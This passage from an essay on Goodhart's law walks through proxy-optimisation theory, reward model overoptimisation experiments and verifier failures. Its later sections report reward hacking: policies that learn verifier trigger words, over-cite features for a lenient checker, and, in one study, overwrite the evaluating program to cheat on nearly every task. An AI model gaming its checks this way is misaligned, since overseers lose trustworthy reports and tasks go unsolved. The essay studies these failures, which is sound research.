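An independent heavy-tailed error meets both definitions, because the regressional one concerns the source of the shortfall and the extremal one concerns whether a learned rule still predicts it. It seems most accurate to call the cause regressional and most of the forecasting mistake extremal. The extremal label matters more to someone deciding how hard to select, because "independent noise" sounds like something a correction of a few per cent will fix.

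When the first label applies, selection cannot leave the goal below its starting average, but it may still fail without warning. Gui and colleagues show that if two populations differ only in the top fraction δ of options by proxy value, the average results of best-of-k selection in them differ by at most kδ times the range of the goal. If δ is one in a million and k is a thousand, the averages differ by at most a thousandth of that range. A rare heavy-tailed component in the error could therefore go unnoticed through years of successful selection and still eliminate the whole gain in a wide enough search.

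## Errors that depend on the goal, and limits on what is possible

When a proxy's error is independent of the goal, strong selection on the proxy may achieve no more than picking at random, but it cannot do worse on average, because options with large errors are as good on average as the others. It can do worse when large errors occur mostly in bad options.

### A fair proxy that picks the worst options

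Suppose an investor ranks fund managers by last year's return. Managers with above-average skill invest steadily and earn returns that match their skill. The others gamble, and the less skilled they are, the more they stake. The gambles are fair, so each of these managers also earns a return that matches their skill on average. But bad managers who happened to win will fill the top of the ranking.

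Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out a case of this kind with a coin flip. The goal V has density 0.5·e^(−|v|), which peaks sharply at zero and has an equal exponential tail on each side. There is no error when v is zero or more, but when v is negative, the coin flip sets the error to either +(v² − v) or −(v² − v). The error averages zero at every goal value, so the proxy is fair in the same sense as the university's exam.

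When the coin favours a bad option, its proxy is v + v² − v = v². An option worth −5 therefore scores 25 half the time and −35 the other half. Two groups of options can reach a threshold t above zero:

1. Good options with V of at least t. These make up 0.5·e^(−t) of the population, and their goal averages t + 1.
2. Bad options with V of −√t or less and a lucky coin. These make up 0.25·e^(−√t), and their goal averages −(√t + 1).

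Averaging over both groups gives

E[V | U ≥ t] = [0.5·e^(−t)·(t + 1) − 0.25·e^(−√t)·(√t + 1)] / [0.5·e^(−t) + 0.25·e^(−√t)].

| Threshold t | Options kept | Share of these with a negative goal | Average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 28% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 13% | 47% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 79% | −1.3 |
| 9 | 1.25% | 99.5% | −3.9 |
| 25 | 1 in 590 | Nearly 100% | −6.0 |

Mild selection helps, and the average goal value peaks at a threshold of about 1.1. The gain has disappeared by the time selection keeps only 8 per cent of the options, and the average then falls without limit. This happens because a good option must be worth 25 to score 25, while a bad option worth −5 can reach the same score by chance, with an error of +30. The guarantee for errors that are independent of the goal does not apply here, because an error of +30 occurs only when the goal is exactly −5.

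The proxy in this example is poor even before it is optimised. Its correlation with the goal is only 0.31, and its errors grow quickly as the goal value falls, from ±2 at a goal value of −1 to ±30 at −5. Someone who checked a sample of bad options would notice that their scores were very unreliable. Kwa and Thomas left it as an exercise to find a similar example in which the variance of the error never exceeds 1.

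### When the errors look equally large everywhere

Theorem 6 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang provides such an example. The goal is never positive and averages −1, and worse values are exponentially rarer. At each goal value g, the error takes a fixed negative value half the time and follows a power law otherwise. They choose the numbers so that the error has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value, and only the tail differs. The density of the power law falls with exponent 4 + 1/(1 − g), which is 5 for the best options, 4.5 for an option worth −1 and 4.1 for an option worth −9. Huge errors are therefore slightly more common among worse options.

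At a high threshold m, the number of selected options worth −h is roughly proportional to

exp(−h − ln m / (1 + h)).

The first term comes from the rarity of bad options, and the second from their thicker tails. The expression is largest at h = √(ln m) − 1, which grows without limit as m rises. From this, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average goal falls to minus infinity at least as fast as some multiple of −√(ln m).

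The average falls extremely slowly. If the error has the same standard deviation as the goal, the average is still above −3 when selection keeps one option in ten trillion, whereas the coin-flip example reaches −6 at one in 590. So the theorem shows that nobody can rule out unlimited harm by checking that a proxy's errors have the same mean and variance for good and bad options. But the population in the proof would lead to little harm in any search that somebody could carry out.

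### Light tails are not enough

The goal can grow without limit when the error is normal and independent of the goal. When readers questioned the independence assumption, someone on Kwa and Thomas's side of the discussion guessed that much of this would hold without it, and that selection might always keep some of its gain as long as the error was light-tailed at every goal value. A counterexample posted later in the discussion makes this look doubtful.

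In the counterexample, the goal value V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. In the comparison population, the error has this same normal distribution for every value of V. The only difference is that the proxy in the counterexample measures the best and worst options perfectly.

| Threshold | Average goal if every option has the error | Average goal if only options between −1 and 1 have it |
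|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.57 |
| Limit | None | 1 |

The comment that introduced the example gave the limit as 0, but direct calculation gives 1. At a very high threshold, nearly all the selected options come from the middle group, and within that group the options close to 1 need the smallest errors to reach the threshold. In either case, making the proxy more accurate removes the unlimited gain.

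When every option has the error, the likeliest way to score 10 is to have a goal value of 2 and an error of 8. In the counterexample, an option worth 2 has no error, so it scores exactly 2. An option can score 10 only by being worth 10, which is ten standard deviations above average, or by being worth about 1 and having an error of 9, which is four and a half standard deviations. The second is far more common. Unlimited gains under independence therefore depend on large errors being as likely for excellent options as for mediocre ones.

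The result in this example is worse if only options with goals between −2 and −1 have the error. By the same reasoning, the limit is then −1, below the average of 0 that random choice would give. The error is still normal or absent at every goal value, and it still averages zero.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that dependence does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance. Their abstract states this more broadly, for light-tailed goals and errors, which seems to contradict the counterexample. In a jointly normal population, the average error can rise or fall with the goal, but the spread of the error is the same at every goal value. The counterexample varies that spread, so the theorem does not cover it.

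The variance condition does not explain the difference either. In the counterexample, the error has an overall variance of about 2.7, more than the goal's variance of 1. Reducing the error's standard deviation in the middle group from 2 to 1 lowers the error's overall variance to 0.68, but the limit is still 1. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's criteria, this is a weak Goodhart effect, because the average goal stays below its maximum, whereas their normal case is benign. The counterexample is consistent with the theorem, but the summary in the abstract overstates what the theorem proves.

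Their second case is a harsher example of dependence. The goal is exponential with mean 1, so its lowest possible value is 0. An option with goal v has an error above x with probability

exp(−v · ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)),

where η is the smallest possible error and b is a constant. Across all options together, the error follows a power law whose density falls with exponent b. At a high threshold m, the average goal is about (η/m)^(b−1), so it tends to 0, the worst possible value. With η = 1 and b = 3, a threshold of 10 reduces the average from 1 to about 0.01.

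With b = 5 the same threshold reduces the average to about 0.0001, even though the error's overall tail is lighter. Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that this reverses the independent case, where a lighter tail does less harm. The reversal arises because they link the goal and the error so that only options with a goal close to zero can have very large errors, and a larger b makes this link stricter. For b above 2, the error of any option with a positive goal has a tail lighter than an exponential. The heavy tail appears only when all the options are pooled, so somebody who tested the errors separately at each goal level would miss it.

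### A shared budget

All these examples simply stipulate how error depends on the goal. Scarcity is one reason why it might do so in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose instructions mention only some of them. The model rests on these assumptions:

- The person is better off whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same.
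- Every increase in any attribute uses up some of a limited budget.
- The robot raises its proxy, which depends only on the mentioned attributes, as far as the budget allows.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one of those attributes slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, which would increase the proxy's value.

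Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers want to maximise the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and a budget limits the sum of the squares of these four quantities to 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with little of these two but plenty of diversity and well-being, and gives up some of the latter pair to gain more of the former.

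| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Gaining the last 0.14 of proxy reduces the goal by 1.86. The budget has a round boundary, which has the same effect as the one in Garrabrant's circle example.

The designers chose a proxy that suited the world they started in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra utility it yields per unit of budget. In this example, sensitivity is one divided by twice the attribute's current level. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for well-being, so the designers should want more revenue. The robot then raises revenue and lowers well-being. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and after that the proxy rewards trades that lower utility.

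The loss in this example is limited, but their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss is unlimited. The theorem requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or makes the world undesirable, and that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall very low. Suppose there are two attributes, A and B, the goal is A + B, and the budget is e^A + e^B ≤ 2. The robot maximises A. It starts from A = B = 0, and by the time it has pushed B down to −10, A has risen to only 0.69 and the goal has fallen to −9.3. Each further cut in B frees a little more budget for A, so the robot never stops cutting. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also count the recommendation system as a case of this theorem. But in that system a negative value uses up budget too, because its square is positive, so the robot has no reason to push diversity or well-being below zero.

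A commenter on Kwa and Thomas's work called the negative result unsurprising and perhaps misleading. If increasing any attribute uses up some of a fixed budget, then once the budget is used up, no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. The commenter argued that in reality, improving one attribute sometimes helps improve another.

The objection is sound, and it affects the result. Suppose that well-being W makes revenue A easier to obtain, because contented users stay longer, and that the budget is A² + W² − AW ≤ 100. A robot that maximises revenue alone will choose A = 11.5 and W = 5.8, because a lower W would reduce the revenue it can obtain. The goal A + W is then 17.3, compared with a best possible value of 20. The robot gives up some well-being but does not drive it to its minimum. Something the proxy omits is most at risk when it contributes nothing to what the proxy includes.

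The same commenter thought more highly of the paper's positive result, in which the person can change the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, a person who always names the currently most sensitive attributes is certain to gain at each step, until the highest sensitivities become equal. If the robot can also hold every unmentioned attribute fixed, the person can reach the best possible state by repeatedly naming the most and least sensitive attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is a demanding requirement, because the list of attributes to hold fixed is long and partly unknown.

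### Where the path meets an edge

Scarcity can also make optimising a proxy work against the goal when both are weighted sums. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study agents that choose actions step by step and collect a reward for each. They describe a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. The weights define a direction in space, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces in this space.

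A two-dimensional example is enough to show what happens. Suppose each policy is a point (x, y) in the triangle defined by x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ −2 and y ≥ −1. The proxy is y and the goal is 2x + y, so the directions in which they increase fastest are 63 degrees apart. Training starts at (0, 0).

1. Training moves straight up, since this raises the proxy fastest. At (0, 1) it meets the edge x + y = 1. Proxy and goal have both risen from 0 to 1.
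2. The only way to keep raising y is to slide along the edge, which lowers x by one for every unit of y. The goal falls by one for each further unit of proxy.
3. Training ends in the corner at (−2, 3). The proxy is 3 and the goal is −1, lower than at the start.

The proxy and goal diverge here because the edge blocks the direction that improved both. The example has no noise, and neither formula changes at the edge. If the goal were 0.5x + y instead, the angle would be only 27 degrees, and the goal would keep rising along the same edge.

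Karwowski and colleagues show that this holds generally for training that always takes the steepest available path. As long as the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts away from the faces, the true reward rises at first. The path turns each time it meets a new face, and the true reward may then start to fall. The proxy also rises more slowly after each turn, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely as training goes on. Their rule for stopping before the true reward falls therefore needs an upper limit on the angle.

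To see how often the true reward falls, they ran experiments in four kinds of small simulated environment: grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and randomly generated worlds of up to 512 states. In each, they drew two reward functions at random. They used one as the true reward and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies, from very similar to the true reward to nearly unrelated. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward.

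The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the effect is common but not universal. But the percentage depends heavily on the design. It includes any fall, however small, and a different mixture of close and distant proxies would have changed it. People also do not choose real reward functions at random. The experiments do establish that the effect needs no special construction, because it occurred with random rewards in ordinary test environments. They also show that, four times in five, an imperfect proxy could be optimised fully without the true reward falling after an initial rise.

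### Does independence leave out the main danger?

The sharpest criticism of the theory of independent errors is that it models the wrong kind of failure. One critic argued that people worry about Goodhart's law because proxies behave differently in different domains, and did not expect such failures to behave at all like independent noise. Smiling human faces usually indicate happy people, but they would not in a world with many more lifelike dummies than humans. Similarly, a clever expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but not one that contains superhumanly skilled manipulation. Another reader asked in what realistic situation the error would be independent of the goal, and expected to ask the same about any weaker condition that made a theorem possible.

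Replying to a related comment, one of the authors conceded that extremal Goodhart was more important overall, but said they had not been trying to model it. Earlier work, including the paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, had already formalised it, and the author found it more interesting that things could go badly even when the error was independent of the goal. To get outcomes worse than no selection, they would have had to assume some dependence between the two, and they could not think of a simple assumption of that kind.

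A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests how an ordinary modelling mistake may make a proxy's error depend on the goal. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy and the goal use the same formula for the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds, but the proxy underestimates how fast tastes drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest proxy value, 61,099, had a goal value of 986, while the highest goal value of any version was 56,539.

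The error here results from how each version interacts with the user, so it can hardly be independent of the goal. But the satisfaction formula exaggerates the effect. It gives up to 100,000 points for a round when the content matches the user's taste almost exactly, and very few for a near miss. A single lucky match can outweigh all the other rounds, and that match disappears if the user's tastes drift a little faster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider the simulation compelling evidence of what happens in practice.

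The critics seem right that the worst failures involve dependence between the error and the goal, as in the coin-flip example. The assumption of independence matters most for the theory's reassuring result about light-tailed errors. One can expect unlimited gains from a proxy with such errors only if they are also independent of the goal, or linked to it in some equally harmless way. The theory's warning about the harm from heavy-tailed errors depends on the assumption too, since the heavy-tailed error in the bivariate t distribution does no such harm. Predicting what strong selection will do therefore requires knowing which options have the large errors, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

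## What experiments with reward models show

To tell which failure has occurred, one needs to know the goal value of the selected options, and nobody can look that up for a trained AI system. Developers of a language model usually want answers that people would judge to be good. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and use these choices to train a reward model that can score any answer. The score is the proxy, and the developers optimise the language model to raise it. To measure the goal as well, they would have to ask people about thousands of new answers at every stage.

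### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose score they defined as the goal. This model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and used them as proxies. Because the labels were perfectly consistent, the proxies' errors came from their limited size and data.

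They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. In best-of-k selection, the model wrote up to 60,000 answers to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, training made the model itself more likely to write answers that score highly.

They tracked both scores against KL divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. One takes the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and averages this over the answers that the new policy writes. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of 0. For best-of-k selection they used the expression ln k − (k − 1)/k, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 10.0 for 60,000. (*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives this expression as an upper bound. The true value is smaller if the model often repeats an answer.)

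With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Optimising past the peak is known as overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score R:

- best-of-k selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can differ between proxies. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different curves, not by deriving them from a theory, and the second formula cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

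The best-of-k formula equals α√KL − β·KL. It peaks at a distance d = √KL of α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). One of the paper's captions mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score rather than the distance at which it occurs. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5.

| Answers compared | KL divergence | Gold score if β were 0 | Gold score with β = 0.2 |
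|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The loss past the peak is small here because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Halving β to 0.1 would double the height of the peak, but reaching that peak would take about 200 billion answers.

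For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is a gold score of 1.8 at a KL divergence of 20. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-k selection, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods optimise. The methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score.

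The gold model is itself an imperfect judge, as one of the paper's samples shows. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so the experiment counts it as a better answer than the sponge. As Gao and his co-authors acknowledge, the curves describe the gap between the two reward models and leave out the gap between the gold model and people.

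### What α and β are meant to measure

Gao and his co-authors link their formulas to Garrabrant's categories through a "regressional identity", which is the shrinkage formula from the exam example. They prove it for a normal goal and independent normal noise, and prove an approximate version for any noise confined to a very narrow range. In both cases, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. Because the observed gold score fell, they concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

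They thought the extremal effect was the main cause of the fall. As optimisation proceeds, the policy writes answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length even where extra length no longer helps. They expected the causal effect to look much like the regressional one in their data, and they thought their models were too weak to produce the adversarial one.

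On this reading, β mostly reflects the extremal effect. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d, and the regressional effect is the difference between its slope and α. The normal case supports this reading. The winner's average proxy score there is 1.30, 1.33 and 1.36 times d for ten, a thousand and a million options, which is nearly a straight line. The average goal is a fixed fraction of that score, so its line is also nearly straight, with a lower slope and almost no β.

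Two details fit this reading less well. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for proxies of every size, but α should rise with size because a larger, more accurate proxy should have less error to select. Gao and his co-authors also rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's preferences on ordinary answers as closely as possible. This resembles replacing an exam mark of 80 with the 74 it is worth on average, so it should already have removed most of the regressional overestimate. Any remaining gap between the slopes is therefore hard to attribute to ordinary noise.

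A reader commenting on *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a post about the paper, saw no reason why the Goodhart effects should separate so neatly. One of the researchers replied that the regressional effect separates cleanly only for noise that satisfies the assumptions of the identity, and agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

### Other errors that produce the same fall

β can be positive even when the link between proxy and goal is the same outside the training data, as the worked case with an independent power-law error shows. Keeping the top fraction q of options has a KL divergence of ln(1/q), so we can plot this case against d too. The average goal is 0.25 above its starting value at d = 0.8 and about 0.42 above it near d = 1.6, then falls to 0.25 above it at d = 2.5 and 0.06 at d = 3.4. Fitting the best-of-k formula to this curve would give a positive β, even though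 every option drew its error from the same distribution.

The β term therefore measures how far the gold score departs from the straight line it follows under mild optimisation. This is close to the extremal part of the shortfall defined earlier, but it does not identify the cause of the departure.

Normally distributed errors can also make the goal value fall, if their spread depends on that value. Gui and colleagues simulated errors that were largest for the worst options. In four of six such settings, the average goal value rose and then fell as the search grew to 512 options, and in the worst setting it ended lower than random choice would have given. Ordinary accuracy was little help in predicting this, since rank accuracy was still 0.83 in one of the settings that failed.

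Under best-of-k selection, an independent error cannot push the average goal below its starting value, so a gold score below zero would rule out independence. The fitted formula does fall below zero once d exceeds α/β. In the invented example, though, reaching that point would require comparing more than 200 billion answers, so the negative score is a distant extrapolation rather than an observed result.

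### The tails of real reward models

Independent errors could have caused the fall only if their tails were heavy enough or their distribution irregular enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* reports measurements on two open reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. The researchers collected scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). They also had Starling score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, a language model.

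The Pythia model's scores for random tokens were approximately normal. Starling's scores for text generated by Llama were also approximately normal, though somewhat skewed towards low values. Starling's scores for random tokens included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how slowly a tail falls, was about 0.2 among the highest scores but fluctuated among lower ones. A steady 0.2 would normally indicate a power law in which the chance of exceeding x falls as x⁻⁵. According to the paper, the evidence is also compatible with a light tail, and the Llama results matter more because developers optimise language models, not random token generators.

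A sample of 16,000 is too small to show much about anything rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences by changing tokens step by step. The best sequence they found scored only 2.24, and Llama would write it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that wrote it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Best-of-k selection with the same KL divergence could choose from about 1.7 million ordinary answers. If the reward had a very heavy tail, a policy could have gained an enormous reward with very little KL divergence. The researchers found no sequence that would allow this, but they searched only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

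*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise remarks that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt. Its experiments on heavy tails therefore had to add them to the reward artificially.

All this concerns the tail of the reward, U = V + X, whereas the theorems depend on the tail of the error X. A heavy upper tail in the error would show up in the reward if goal and error were independent, but otherwise the two can cancel. Suppose a reward model gives a dangerous piece of medical advice a score of 2, when its true value is −1,000. The error is 1,002, but the score looks ordinary. A reward model that treated many harmful answers this way could have normally distributed scores and heavy-tailed errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* mentions such cancellation but considers it unusual. It may be more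 common than that, because a reward model will make this kind of error when it fails to detect that an answer is very harmful.

Even light-tailed errors can do harm if they depend on the goal. The paper uses this to explain why the gold score fell in the 2022 experiment although reward models look light-tailed. Answers with a large error may have features that raise the proxy score but work against the goal. The paper leaves open two other explanations. A better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones do not. Dependence seems the most plausible of the three because it fits the light-tailed measurements and doesn't require OpenAI's models to be unusual.

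### Noise that can be measured again

The regressional effect is easiest to isolate by measuring the selected option again with fresh noise. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search for better instructions for an AI system that writes research reports. A noisy AI judge scored the results of seven candidates on 24 tasks. The best candidate raised the score from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 new tasks, the same change raised it only from 0.702 to 0.781, so about two fifths of the apparent gain remained. The paper attributes the loss to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. The same judge scored the new tasks, so this comparison cannot detect any consistent mistakes by the judge.

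*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the optimizer's curse to an AI system that proposes several changes to itself and keeps the one that measures best. Apart from any error that the candidates share, the overstatement is

(1 − h²) · σ · κ,

where h² plays the role of b in the exam example, σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, and κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal values as there are candidates. With ten candidates, h² = 0.5 and σ = 4 points, the winner measures about 6.2 points above the average candidate, and 3.1 of these are error.

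The effect can also cause a system to keep harmful changes. Suppose a change makes the system worse by e points, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e, and the system keeps any change that appears to help. By the paper's calculation, when the system keeps such a change, the measurement is too high by 1.53e on average, so the change looks like an improvement of about half a point for every point of harm.

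The same check does not work on a reward model, because the model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its error on that answer is fixed. Collecting new answers mixes the two effects again, since new answers from an optimised policy may also be of an unfamiliar kind.

### Do the 2022 curves still hold?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with current models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested best-of-k selection on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.

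Gao and his co-authors found no clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues later found that the highest gold score reached at any search size grows roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peaks and ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for the square root is weak there. It is stronger for the larger proxies. Growth is very slow under either rule. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

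They derive the rule from a model in which the goal values of possible answers are independent and normal, and the policy learns about them only through M comparisons. If σ is the standard deviation of the goal, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then the gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

At first K is the smaller term, and the limit grows with √K, in line with the early part of the 2022 curves. Later the information in the comparisons becomes the smaller term, and the limit stops rising. With a proxy that made perfect use of the comparisons, the gold score would then level off rather than fall. Limited data alone therefore explains why the gold score stops rising, but not why it declines afterwards.

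In some runs, Aouad and his co-authors added random mistakes that changed about a third of the labels. The peaks still followed nearly the same rule. Comparing these runs with the others isolates the effect of noisy labels, but not the effect of unfamiliar answers, because the proxies in both sets of runs scored the same pools of answers.

The exact shape of the 2022 curves is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, which Gao and his co-authors had used for best-of-k selection, fitted about equally well. Results of this kind therefore do not determine how β enters the formula, which is another reason to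 interpret its value cautiously.

A fall also seems to be uncommon in searches of ordinary size. Gui and his co-authors tested four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems, with 256 answers to each problem and known correct solutions. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the eight curves had a statistically supported decline. The researchers also analysed public collections with 32 answers per prompt, from four language models on five kinds of task. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. These results do not contradict the 2022 curves, because the peak may lie beyond 256 answers. They suggest that someone who uses a current reward model to choose among a few dozen answers will usually stay on the rising part of the curve.

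### Separating noise from an unfamiliar input

The same experiments include a comparison that comes close to separating the two effects. Gui and his co-authors kept the answers and the reward model fixed and changed only the model's input. In one condition, a reward model called Tulu scored answers to mathematics problems without being given the questions. The share of correct choices peaked when Tulu chose among only four answers, compared with 64 when it had the questions, and at 256 answers the share was 6 percentage points below the peak. In this condition, the top 1 per cent of answers by score were correct less often than the average answer.

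Hiding the question removes information, which should make the scores noisier, but it also gives the reward model an input in an unfamiliar format. The researchers therefore added a condition that hid the content of the question but kept its place in the conversation. The reward model still lacked the information, but the clear decline disappeared. Results peaked at 96 answers, and the drop after that was less than 1 percentage point and not statistically significant.

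This suggests that the unfamiliar format caused the failure, and that missing information alone was not enough to cause it. The evidence is limited because it comes from one reward model and one set of problems, and removing the question entirely caused no clear decline on the other set. But unlike the curves against KL divergence, this comparison changes the input while holding the selection pressure and the answers constant.

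### Rewards from automatic checkers

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program or another model, called the verifier, checks answers, for example by comparing a result with an answer key or running code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifiers' mistakes and found that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it occurs.

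Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate of ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones at a rate of ρ⁻, and its mistakes depend on nothing else. A correct answer then earns

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

more than a wrong one on average. If both rates are 40 per cent, J is 0.2. Correct answers earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, so training still pushes in the right direction, but more slowly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi report, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5 to 72 per cent even though the experimenters had reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 76 per cent. This tolerance has limits, since another model collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent.

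Mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger do far more damage. In a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues, a policy trained on arithmetic tasks with a correct verifier got 85.6 per cent of answers right. When the verifier also accepted any wrong answer containing the word "python", accuracy was 0.6 per cent. When it instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the policy used it at the start of training.

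This separates random errors from exploitable ones, but an exploitable error is not necessarily an extremal one. The policy sometimes used the trigger words before training, so someone who compared ordinary answers with and without them could have found the fault. The policy also raises its reward by inserting a word that doesn't help with the arithmetic, which fits causal Goodhart at least as well as extremal Goodhart. And because each answer earns either 0 or 1, a policy's average reward can become extreme but the reward for a single answer cannot.

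Another study in the survey gives a clearer sign of distribution shift. A verifier without an answer key rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers, but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. Error rates measured on ordinary answers can therefore be far too low for later ones. However, Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how these rates change during reinforcement learning.

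*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same model for 150 steps against different verifiers and scored every answer with an exact verifier. The task was to explain decisions by citing the features that determine them. In the control run, which trained on the exact score, that score rose from 0.731 to 0.871 on new cases. Another run used a verifier that gave high scores to answers that cited too many features. That verifier's score reached 0.940, while the exact score fell to 0.667. In one such answer, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. The fall is modest and rests on 96 test cases, but both runs used the same starting model and training method, so the faulty verifier is the likely cause.

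Performance on the goal does not always fall when the proxy becomes useless. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning with a reward for surface features of its answers. The reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a measure of correct answers stayed close to zero. Gupta and Joshi report a similar case in which programs were scored with incomplete tests. The training reward was inflated by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

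Some recent failures do not follow a smooth curve. In one study from the survey, a model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its attempts failed at first and became rarer, but later they succeeded. By the end it cheated in 99.9 per cent of cases and solved 1.2 per cent of the tasks. No curve fitted to the early part of such a run would have predicted this result. Gao and his co-authors had warned that their formulas might break down once models could manipulate the proxy.

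## Why the two failures call for opposite remedies

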